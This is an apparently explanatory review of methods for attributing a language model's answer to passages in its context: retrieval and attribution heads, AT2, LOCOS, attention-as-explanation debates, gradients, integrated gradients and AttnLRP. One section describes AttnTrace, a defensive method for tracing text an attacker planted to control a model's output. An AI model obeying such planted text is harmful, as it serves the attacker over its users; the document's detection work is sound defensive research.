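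*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) suggests why some heads serve both purposes. The study used *relevance propagation*, which starts from the answer's logit and divides it backwards among the components that produced it. It ranked heads by comparing each one's share when the model took a false answer from a passage with its share when the model answered correctly without one. The 100 heads at the passage end of the ranking became the *in-context heads*, and the 100 at the other end became the *parametric heads*. Sets chosen this way cannot overlap, so their separation isn't evidence of separate circuits.

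In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, disabling the parametric heads had little effect on answers from the context, but disabling the in-context heads reduced accuracy even when there was no document. Kahardipraja and colleagues attribute the second result to *task heads*, in-context heads that process the question instead of retrieving the answer.

To test this, they recorded the outputs of 40 task heads while the model processed a question about a person's life, such as their place of birth. They then inserted these outputs while the model processed another person's biography without a question. The model answered the missing question with 94.75% recall, compared with 18% for random heads. Some of the heads in both of Basu and colleagues' circuits could be task heads, since a model needs to process the question wherever the answer comes from. Others, such as L31H7, could simply have a large influence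 on whatever the model generates.

### From a circuit to a single head

A circuit of 14 heads doesn't provide an attribution directly, because the heads attend to different places. Basu and colleagues looked for the head whose attention was most concentrated, which they measured by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*j*) log *p*(*j*)

Here *p*(*j*) is the share of the head's attention within the context that goes to token *j*. If all of it goes to one token, the entropy is 0. If the head spreads it evenly over 100 tokens, the entropy is about 4.6 with natural logarithms.

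The paper found a few heads in each model's context circuit that had low entropy and attended mainly to the answer, including L18H30 in Vicuna, and L17H24 and L27H20 in Llama-3-8B. For Llama-3-70B, it listed 13 heads and chose L52H19. Its attribution method, ATTNATTRIB, reads the attention weights of one such head.

Low entropy would not be enough to identify these heads without the earlier search, because a head fixed on an irrelevant token also has low entropy. For Llama-3-70B, a plot also compares each head's entropy with how accurately the head pointed to the answer in the probe passages. Other heads in the circuits also attended to the answer but spread more of their attention elsewhere.

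This criterion selects the head that is easiest to read, which may not be the one with the greatest effect on the answer. L18H30 ranks second in Vicuna's context circuit, behind L24H8, and L52H19 also ranks second in its list. Even a well-chosen head shows only part of how the model produced the answer.

### Choosing heads by where they attend

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) began the search for such heads with a simpler test. It used a *needle-in-a-haystack* task, in which the model has to find a short statement (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text. The test counts how often a head's highest attention weight falls on a token in the needle as the model writes that same token. Heads that do this often are called *retrieval heads*.

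Fewer than 5% of the heads met this description, but all the long-context models in the study had some. When these heads were removed, the models failed to retrieve the information and produced made-up answers. Removing random heads did not have this effect. The test takes little compute because it needs no corrupted inputs or patching, but it detects only heads that copy words exactly.

*Query-focused retrieval heads*, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, do not have to copy anything. The score adds up the attention that a head gives from the question to the passages that contain the evidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, write it as:

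QR(*h*) = (1/|*Q*|) Σ *A*(*q*, *j*)

*A*(*q*, *j*) is the head's attention from question token *q* to evidence token *j*, and |*Q*| is the number of tokens in the question. The sum runs over all question and evidence tokens. Li and colleagues averaged the score over 1,000 examples and kept the 16 best heads.

These heads are good at finding relevant text. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several passages, untrained heads from a model with 4 billion parameters ranked 71% of the supporting passages in the top five, compared with 63% for an embedding model twice the size. But the score only measures which passages the model attends to while reading the question, before it writes anything, so the answer may still have come from somewhere else.

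Some heads attend strongly to the position of the evidence whatever the question is. Wang, Li and colleagues (*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, 2026) corrected for this by measuring attention again with an uninformative question and subtracting the result from the original measurement. They studied 18 models, including some that process images, video and sound. When they removed the top 5% of heads from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, its accuracy at repeating a number spoken in a video fell from 98.3% to 0%. Removing random heads from the same layers left it at 96.9%.

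In the eight models that accept both sound and video, 69–83% of the selected heads were the same whether the number was spoken or shown on screen. The overlap was lower between spoken numbers and objects in natural images. The choice of heads seems to depend more on the kind of information being retrieved than on the form in which it appears. Heads found with place names may therefore be a poor choice for other kinds of information, such as numbers in a table, though the study did not test this.

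### Choosing heads by what they write

Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but each head also transforms that information before adding it to the residual stream. Two heads can therefore attend equally to the same word but add quite different information to the stream.

Suppose a passage says that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who has been to Paris. This is *non-literal* retrieval, because the question and the passage share no informative word. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and make "Yuki" more probable. Wu and colleagues' test would not count this as retrieval, because the word the head attends to isn't the word the model outputs. Their test works much better for *literal* retrieval, where the model copies the words the head attends to.

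Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure the writing directly with a method called LOCOS. For a head and a source token *j*, the contribution to the answer is:

φ(*j*) = α(*j*) × [*u* · *w*(*j*)]

α(*j*) is the attention weight on the token, *w*(*j*) is the list of numbers that the head would write from that token at full attention, and *u* is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the answer. A head that attends strongly but writes something unrelated gets a score near zero.

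LOCOS then adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the other text. In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, a head gives only 8% of its attention to the word "Kiasma", but this adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". The needle's 12 tokens together add 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the needle scores about 4.5 more than an average stretch. The head would rank highly even though most of its total contribution came from outside the needle. That is reasonable when the aim is to choose heads that respond to a particular passage.

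They tested the heads on *NoLiMa*, a benchmark by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) that avoids literal matches between question and needle. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Disabling its top 50 LOCOS heads reduced the score to 0, while disabling the top 50 heads from Wu and colleagues' test reduced it to 0.292. Disabling the same 50 LOCOS heads had little effect on arithmetic or on recalling facts from memory. Basu and colleagues did not report this check for their context circuit.

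LOCOS selects heads that promote the answer, so Gema and colleagues tested whether disabling just any heads that do so would hurt performance. They disabled 50 heads that promoted the answer mainly from outside the needle, and performance hardly changed.

Measuring what the heads write accounts for only part of the improvement. In another control, Gema and colleagues kept the comparison between the needle and the other text but replaced the heads' contributions with attention weights. Disabling the 50 best heads by this measure reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, about halfway between the other two results. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only measure did better than LOCOS. Disabling its top 20 heads reduced the score to 0.118, while disabling the top 20 chosen by LOCOS reduced it to 0.369.

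The heads for literal and non-literal retrieval overlap. In five of the six models tested, disabling LOCOS heads also impaired literal retrieval, though less severely. On MuSiQue, disabling them reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08, but in the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models the heads from Wu and colleagues' test mattered more.

LOCOS and activation patching mostly identify different heads as important. When Gema and colleagues ran both on two models, the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, although both methods tended to rank heads in the upper layers highly. They used the ordinary form of patching, which includes a head's effects through later components, whereas LOCOS counts only what the head writes directly towards the answer. Patching can also overlook a head when others compensate for its loss. Because the rankings differ, it is difficult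 to treat any one head as the place where the model records its source. They did not run patching on the other four models because it required roughly a hundred times as much computation as LOCOS.

### Heads that change, and heads that match words

All these searches average over many examples to produce a fixed list of heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied Wu and colleagues' test to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads passed at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 passed at least once.

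Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 best, using Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). The average was 0.35. With 13 active heads, that corresponds to eight or nine heads on the fixed list, so the list covers most of the active heads at a typical step, although Lin and colleagues interpret the result as showing that it misses much of the activity. The similarity between the active heads at one step and the next was 0.28, so only about six of the 13 remain active.

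Masking the heads active at each step damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number, on average, from the fixed list. This partly follows from the definition, because the active heads are those attending to the correct word at that moment. Still, it matters for anyone relying on a single head. The stability that Basu and colleagues found with 200 questions concerns averages over questions, and a head with a high average can still attend elsewhere when the model writes a particular word.

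Ma and colleagues studied what guides the attention of such heads. They chose 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct based on their attention from the question to the answer. They processed the question separately from the document, so the heads could not draw on a joint reading of the two. When a word in the question also occurred in the document, these heads gave 8.99% of that word's attention to the position just after the match, compared with 0.38% for other heads. Masking these heads in ordinary use reduced the model's score on a set of long-document tasks from 82.5 to 54.4, while masking random heads from the same layers typically left it at about 79.

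Matching words can find a fact but miss the rest of the evidence. In one task, a chain of five statements gives a variable a value and then passes it to other variables. The question mentions the value, so the heads found the first statement, but they never retrieved all five. The model could use the full chain once it had it. When Ma and colleagues added the missing statements to the retrieved text, the model's score on documents of 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8.

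Ma and colleagues' results on NoLiMa suggest that the heads respond to some similarities of meaning as well as to identical words. With documents of 8,000 tokens, the model scored 34.8 on text chosen by the heads, 31.7 on the full document, and 9.0 on text chosen by BM25, a standard word-matching search. The paper's conclusion that the heads miss evidence that shares no token with the question therefore seems too strong.

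Basu and colleagues' probe questions test this ability only lightly, because they name their subject the same way the passage does. A head chosen with them may work less well when someone asks about "Seattle's famous tower" instead of the Space Needle. It would help to include reworded questions in the probe set when choosing an attribution head.

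## Reading an attribution from attention weights

An attention head assigns weights to single tokens, but a person checking an answer wants a sentence or a passage. Every attribution method based on attention therefore needs a rule for combining the weights across source tokens, answer tokens and heads, and the simplest rule uses only one head.

### One head and one sentence per token

ATTNATTRIB, the method of Basu and colleagues, uses a head chosen in advance and returns a set number of sources, *k*:

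1. Each time the model generates a token of the answer, take the head's attention weights over the context.
2. Find the sentence that contains the highest weight, and store the sentence together with that weight.
3. When the answer is complete, sort the stored sentences by weight.
4. Return the first *k*.

Suppose the altered Space Needle passage has three sentences and the model answers "New York" in two tokens. The weights in this table are invented.

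| Sentence | Highest weight when writing "New" | Highest weight when writing "York" |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle opened in 1962. | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The tower stands in New York. | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Visitors to New York can ride to the top. | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The algorithm stores the second sentence twice, with weights of 0.46 and 0.61. With *k* = 1, it returns that sentence, which is the one the reader needs. With *k* = 2, it returns that sentence twice, because the published algorithm doesn't merge duplicates. One attribution printed in the paper also contains the same sentence twice in a row. The third sentence also names New York, but it never has the highest weight, so the algorithm never stores it.

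A longer answer can cause a different error. If the model writes "The Space Needle is in New York", the head might put a weight of 0.70 on "Needle" in the first sentence while copying the name, and that sentence would then rank first. It is safer to apply the method only to the words that answer the question.

Real documents often mention the answer several times. Basu and colleagues show two examples, where the answers are "Russia" and "Gujarat", and report that the head picked out the correct mention in both. Two examples are too few to show how reliable this is. Finding out which mention affected the answer would require removing each one in turn.

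A high weight also doesn't show that the answer came from the context. When the passage had a dash in place of the answer and the model answered from memory, the attribution head still attended strongly to the dash. The head seems to attend to the place where the answer should be, whether or not the model uses what is there.

### Why averaging all the heads can fail

Averaging the weights of all the heads avoids the search for a suitable head. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found that this works quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, although earlier work had found it effective for some other models. For example, a model might have 1,024 heads, of which ten each give half their attention to the right sentence, while the other 1,014 each give 1% to that sentence and 2% to an irrelevant one. The irrelevant sentence would then have the higher average, about 2.0% compared with about 1.5%.

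Attention in real models is also unevenly distributed across heads. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on text from novels. A third of the heads carried half of the attention that did not go to sinks. Most heads also combined several operations, and in the median head the main operation accounted for less than a quarter of the non-sink attention.

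How much averaging across heads hurts probably depends on the model. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) used attention to choose which layers to compare during generation, which is a different task from attribution. In some models a few heads carried the useful signal, but Gemma-7B did best with all its heads.

### Learning how much each head counts

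AT2 (Attribution with Attention), the method of Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, uses every head but learns a coefficient for each. It first computes how much attention head *h* gives to a source *s* while the model writes the statement *Y*:

*a*(*h*, *s*) = (1/|*Y*|) Σ *A*(*h*, *i*, *j*)

*A*(*h*, *i*, *j*) is the head's attention to context token *i* when the model generates answer token *j*, and |*Y*| is the number of tokens in the statement. The sum runs over all tokens in the source and all tokens in the statement. The score of the source is then

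score(*s*) = Σ θ(*h*) *a*(*h*, *s*)

where the sum runs over all heads and θ(*h*) is the coefficient of head *h*. If all the coefficients are equal, the ranking is the same as with average attention, and training starts from there.

To get training data, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry masked each context token with probability one half, so that no head in any layer could attend to it. For each of 32 random masks per example, they recorded the probability that the model still gave to its original statement. The prediction for each mask is the sum of the remaining tokens' scores. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these predictions and the recorded probabilities, after transforming the probabilities to spread out values near 0 and 1.

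In one example, Phi-3.5-mini generated the statement that the kicker Neil Rackers made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The head with the highest coefficient attended to clearly relevant words in the match report, while average attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token. The large coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini are mostly in the middle layers, whereas those for Llama-3.1-8B are spread more evenly across layers. This may partly explain why averaging fails for Phi-3.5-mini.

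Correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores, and the method computes it separately for each example. The scores can therefore rank the sources for one statement, but training does not ensure that a score of 0.4 for one statement is comparable with 0.2 for another. Low scores for all the sources therefore also do not show that the model answered from memory.

### What it costs

Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 maskings each, or 64,000 forward passes (runs of the text through the model). A method that removes text afresh for every statement, at 32 passes per statement, would use that many after about 2,000 statements. A method that needs 256 passes per statement would do so after about 250. Training AT2 would therefore soon save computation for an airline with a busy chatbot, but someone checking a single contract would benefit only if coefficients for the same model already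 existed. Reusing coefficients seems reasonable, since those learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the target dataset.

On an A100 graphics processor (GPU), AT2 scored a new statement in less than half the time of one forward pass of Llama-3.1-8B and about an eighth of the time of the backward pass that a gradient requires. AT2's time includes recomputing the attention weights, which is often necessary because fast attention code such as FlashAttention does not store them.

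Not storing the weights saves memory. With 10,000 tokens of text, each head has a table of 100 million weights, and 1,024 heads would need roughly 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An attribution needs only the rows for the answer, which take about 0.4 gigabytes for an answer of 20 tokens. A program can recompute these rows from saved *hidden states*, the values of the residual stream at each layer. Basu and colleagues describe attribution from one head as "free", which is literally true only if the software keeps the weights, but recomputing them for a single head takes little extra computation. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) more simply ran the same text through the model again with ordinary attention code.

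In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) average the attention weights across the heads of one layer just above the middle of the model. They run the prompt and the finished answer through a compressed copy of the model, stop below that layer, and compute only the weights they need. The table gives their average time per attributed span, in milliseconds, for Qwen2 7B on three question-answering datasets.

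| Method | QuoteSum | VERI-GRAN | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, their code | 22.7 | 265.0 | 123.4 |
| Attention, standard library code | 141.9 | 1,679.5 | 790.5 |
| Hidden-state matching | 84.5 | 538.5 | 184.4 |
| Gradients | 2,921.8 | 7,213.7 | 21,780.5 |

The gradient method needed three GPUs for VERI-GRAN and ASQA, while the others ran on one. The gap between the first two rows shows how much an attention method's speed depends on its code.

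### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about attention weights before large language models became common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and then use one layer of attention to combine the results into a prediction. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing those weights should change the prediction.

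Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by the effect of removing each word, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For questions about CNN news articles, attention had an average τ of 0.20 with gradients and 0.16 with removal. For film reviews, the figures were about 0.37 and 0.30. The gradient and removal rankings generally agreed considerably better with each other. Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. In one negative review, the network gave "waste" a high attention weight, but a very different set of weights that emphasised "was" produced practically the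 same prediction.

The likely reason is that the network had already mixed information between words, so its representation of "was" could carry some of the meaning of "waste". In a simpler network without this mixing, agreement with gradients rose to 0.48 for the news questions and about 0.65 for the film reviews. Transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so the same concern applies to them.

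Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a more moderate conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?* According to Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's summary, they found that an attention weight helps predict the effect of setting that weight to zero, but gradients predict it better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence of weak correlation but rejected the argument from altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights freely for each text, whereas a trained network computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. They also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, not the only one, so an alternative explanation does not make it false.

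Wiegreffe and Pinter found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one news task, giving every word equal weight lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights on such tasks could show little. On the tasks they kept, they successfully trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, although the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had constructed. They then gave both sets of weights to a simple network that processed each word in isolation. When identifying diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights also did better on two of the other three tasks, which is good evidence that they contain information about which words matter.

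Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only classification, which is quite different from finding an answer in a document. They pointed out that in Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the altered attention had moved to another occurrence of the correct word. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train networks with alternative attention for question answering, but the method did not produce different weights. These results give some reason to trust that attention finds the answer in the text, but they don't help determine which of several mentions the model used.

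AT2 answers part of Jain and Wallace's criticism by learning coefficients that train its scores to agree with the effects of removal. Choosing a head by patching, as Basu and colleagues did, answers less of it. They showed that their circuit's heads affect the answer, but they patched each head's whole output, so they did not test whether the sentence with the highest weight was responsible. Neither method rules out other attention weights that would give the same answer. This matters little for predicting the effect of removing a sentence, but a great deal for giving a unique account of how the model reached its answer.

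### What a weight leaves out

An attention head's output depends on both the weight it gives each token and the vector it writes from that token, but an attribution from attention weights uses only the weight. Suppose that, with a weight of 1, a head would write a vector of length 0.1 from one token and a vector of length 2 from another. If the tokens' actual weights are 0.40 and 0.10, the second contributes five times as much to the output (0.20 against 0.04), even though it has a quarter of the weight.

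*FrugalPrompt* (2025) describes a correction, based on work by Kobayashi and colleagues, that combines each weight with the information it multiplies. The size of a contribution still does not show whether it made the answer more likely, so LOCOS, the head-selection method of Gema and colleagues, also measures its direction. AT2's coefficients can compensate for a head that usually contributes little useful information, but not for differences between the tokens it attends to.

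Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry point out two other limits. Attention weights do not capture interactions, such as two sentences that matter only in combination. The model also attends to whatever helps it predict all the likely next tokens, not just the one it writes. If it gives "New" a probability of 0.5 and "Seattle" 0.4, some heads may attend to clues for Seattle, and the attribution for the answer "New York" would then include those clues.

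Sinks cause the opposite error, a high weight on a token that may contribute little. A head's weights must sum to one even if nothing in the text is relevant, so the weight has to go somewhere, usually to the first token of the input. That token cannot contain any information about the passage, because each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones. Leaving it out is therefore safe, but rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one can mislead. If a head gives 98% of its attention to the first token and 1% to a word in the passage, rescaling turns that 1% into 50%.

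Researchers disagree about sinks inside the passage, which are often full stops. Ding and colleagues treat them as noise and discard any selected token that stands apart from the others. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, suspect that the model uses a full stop to collect information about its sentence, so they keep the tokens with the highest weights. *AgentWatcher* (2026) also keeps the text around such tokens. This view is plausible because a full stop comes after its sentence and can carry information about it, but the full stop might equally attract attention whatever the sentence contains. Removing the sentences would help distinguish these cases.

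### When several passages give the same answer

AttnTrace is designed to find text an attacker planted in the context to control the model's output. It averages attention over all heads and answer tokens, but scores each source using only its *K* highest-scoring tokens, so the many uninformative tokens don't dilute the score.

Its other change deals with repeated evidence. If a head scores *m* tokens identically, they receive equal weights, so none can exceed 1/*m*. A mention of New York that would receive a weight of 0.60 alone might receive only 0.15 if there were four. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing ordinary passages with planted ones that all gave the same false answer, while keeping the total length constant. As the number of planted passages grew, the highest weight on any token in them fell.

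AttnTrace therefore draws *B* random subsets of the sources, runs the model on each subset with the original answer attached, and averages the scores:

score(*s*) = (1/*B*) Σ *e*(*b*, *s*)

*e*(*b*, *s*) is the average over the source's top *K* tokens in subset *b*, or zero if the subset does not include the source. Competing passages are less likely to appear together in a small subset, so each can attract more attention. The formula divides by *B* for every source, so a source can score higher just because the random draw included it more often. This effect evens out with many subsets.

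The method reads the model's internal attention weights, but from contexts that the model did not have when it answered. The extra runs took about 10 seconds per answer in Wang and colleagues' tests, compared with over 100 seconds for TracLLM, which measures the effects of changing the context. Wang and colleagues suggest that AT2 is also vulnerable to repeated evidence, and that the heads it relies on may depend on the task. AT2's success with general training examples is some evidence against this dependence on the task, but planted instructions may be quite unlike those examples.

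### Matching hidden states

Another approach compares the model's hidden states directly. Ding and colleagues describe a method by Phukan and colleagues (2024) that averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens in a middle layer. It then slides a window along the documents, averages the hidden states inside it, and returns the window whose average has the highest cosine similarity to the answer's. Ding and colleagues used windows of eight tokens.

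Comparing hidden states can distinguish "New York" in a sentence about the tower from "New York" in a sentence about hotels, because hidden states depend on the surrounding text. But two positions may have similar hidden states because both represent New York, even if no information passed from one to the other. The method therefore resembles a similarity search, and its results are better evidence that a passage supports the answer than that it contributed to it.

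Averaging attention over a whole phrase can also mix separate facts. Ding and colleagues give the example of an answer saying that a company earned "one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively", where the two facts may come from different documents. Instead of averaging, they select the two prompt tokens that receive the most attention for each answer token and combine the selections.

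When the model processes "one", it has not yet reached "2012", so neither attention nor hidden states can use the year to find the right document. Ding and colleagues analyse the grammar of the finished sentence to find the other words that belong to the same fact, then add those words' attributions to that of "one".

Ding and colleagues use an open model in place of a closed one whose attention weights are inaccessible, as do Wang and colleagues. In Ding and colleagues' tests, attributions from a different model identified influential passages almost as well as those from the model that had written the answer. This suggests that the scores largely reflect which passages would be useful to any model, so they may not show whether the closed model used those passages.

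## Computing an attribution from gradients

A gradient, unlike an attention weight, measures the input's effect on the answer itself, through the MLPs as well as the attention heads. A *backward pass* computes the gradient by starting from the finished answer and working back through the layers to the input, as in training.

### From a token's numbers to a sentence score

The list of numbers with which a token enters the model is its *embedding*, and the token's gradient holds one rate of change for each of them. To get a single score for a token, Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, describe two standard formulas:

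gradient norm: *S*(*i*) = Σ |*g*(*i*, *d*)|

gradient × input: *S*(*i*) = Σ *g*(*i*, *d*) *x*(*i*, *d*)

Here *x*(*i*, *d*) is number *d* in the embedding of token *i*, *g*(*i*, *d*) is its gradient, and the sums run over *d*. Some researchers use the square root of the summed squares as the norm instead.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, 2 and −1, with gradients of 0.3 and 0.1. The L1 norm of the gradient is 0.4, and gradient × input is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. If the gradients were 0.1 and 0.2, the norm would be 0.3, but gradient × input would be zero. The norm measures how sensitive the answer is to the token in any direction, so it can't distinguish a word that favours "New York" from one that counts against it. Gradient × input, which can be negative, estimates how far the log-probability would fall if zeros replaced the embedding, assuming the gradient stays constant as the embedding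 shrinks to zero.

Adding up the token scores gives a score for a sentence. With gradient × input, the sum estimates the effect of replacing all the sentence's embeddings with zeros. A sum of norms has no such meaning, and it favours long sentences. Forty tokens that score 0.02 each add up to 0.80, more than the total for a five-token sentence in which "York" scores 0.60 and the other tokens score almost nothing. Averaging favours short sentences instead. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens, as AttnTrace does with attention, is a reasonable compromise.

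### Why this answer and not another

Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last token before the prediction, which here is "from". That word does matter, because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit it just as well. Yin and Neubig therefore take the gradient of a difference between two outputs:

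*g*\*(*i*) = ∇ [*q*(target) − *q*(foil)]

The *target* is the token the model wrote, the *foil* is an alternative, *q* is the model's output for each (such as the logit), and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the embedding of token *i*. Either scoring formula can then use *g*\* in place of *g*. The word that favours "barking" is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

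For the altered Space Needle passage, the target would be "New" and the foil "Seattle". Words that only indicate that the answer is a city raise both outputs, so their effects largely cancel. This helps with a weakness of attention weights, which include attention to clues for answers the model did not give. But someone has to choose the foil, and a different foil can change the attribution for the same answer.

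Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where a rule of grammar identifies the evidence. For example, after "Many teenagers were helping", the word "teenagers" is the reason to write "themselves" rather than "herself". In GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally matched this evidence better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the evidence and the prediction. This is encouraging for long documents, but the tests used only single sentences and grammatical evidence.

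### When the gradient is zero

A gradient describes the model only at its present input, and an important input can have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a function of one variable:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *f* rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat, which is called *saturation*. At *x* = 2 the slope is 0, so both scoring formulas give *x* a score of 0. But the output is 1 higher than at the *baseline* of *x* = 0, which represents the absence of the input, and only *x* could have caused the rise.

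Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*, then multiplies by the distance:

IG(*i*) = (*x*(*i*) − *x*′(*i*)) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*(*i*) dα

*F* is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. The distance from the baseline to the input is 2, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

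The scores from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called *completeness*. If the model gives "New York" a log-probability 4.4 higher with the passage than at the baseline, the tokens' scores add up to 4.4. In practice, a program averages the gradient over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

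Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, if a function outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number. A method based on Shapley values from game theory also satisfies completeness, but gives half the credit to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result "seems somewhat subjective". The same difficulty could arise when an answer requires two sentences from the source text.

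The gradient of the target's log-probability also shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the target. If only two tokens have any real probability, this gradient is (1 − *p*) times the gradient of the difference between their logits, where *p* is the target's probability. At *p* = 0.99, it is 1% of the logit-difference gradient. Every source's score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of sources doesn't change, but scores for different answers are not comparable. Computing gradients from the logits instead of the log-probability avoids this problem.

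### Choosing a baseline for text

A black image is a natural baseline for a picture, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no word. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings of small magnitude, so a zero embedding represents the least important input possible. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, the notes for a university course on interpretability, lists padding tokens, average embeddings and unrelated text as alternatives, and warns that the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically.

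The baseline determines what the scores measure. If it blanks out the passage but keeps the question, the scores divide the effect of the whole passage among its tokens. If it instead keeps the passage but replaces "New York" with "Los Angeles", every unchanged token scores zero, because *x*(*i*) − *x*′(*i*) is zero, and the replaced words receive all of the attribution. The first baseline is probably better for finding the relevant sentence, while the second is more useful for deciding which of several mentions of New York affected the answer most.

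The straight line between two embeddings is also a problem because the points along it generally don't correspond to any word, and the model was not trained on such inputs. The course notes describe a 2024 variant that follows a path closer to real words and does better on sentiment and question-answering tasks.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Kahardipraja and colleagues used to rank attention heads, can also score the input tokens, and it needs no path of intermediate inputs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its principle as conservation, meaning that the contributions in every layer add up to the answer's logit.

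In a layer that computes weighted sums, the rule is

*R*(*i*) = Σ [*x*(*i*) *w*(*i*, *j*) / (*z*(*j*) + ε)] *R*(*j*)

*R*(*j*) is the relevance of unit *j*, *z*(*j*) is the unit's total, *x*(*i*) *w*(*i*, *j*) is the amount input *i* added to that total, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs added 6 and 2, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and 1.

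Transformers also contain operations that this rule does not cover. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for them, and two show clearly how the method departs from a plain gradient:

- At a function such as ReLU, a gradient is multiplied by the slope, which may be zero. AttnLRP passes the full relevance through.
- Where the model multiplies two quantities, gradient × input counts the product twice. For 2 × 3, it gives 6 to each factor, or 12 in all. AttnLRP gives 3 to each. This matters in attention, which multiplies weights by values.

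AttnLRP also has an approximate rule for *softmax*, the function that turns an attention head's raw scores into weights that sum to one. The whole calculation still takes one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a modified gradient.

Achtibat and colleagues tested it on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, using questions the models answered correctly. The table gives the proportion of these questions for which the highest-scoring token was inside the marked answer.

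| Method | Mixtral 8x7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.94 |

CP-LRP is an earlier form of relevance propagation that treats attention weights as constants. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but did very poorly on Flan-T5-XL, so it is risky to rely on completeness alone. AttnLRP did best overall, but the test only measures whether a method points to where the answer appears in the text. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also use words elsewhere in the text.

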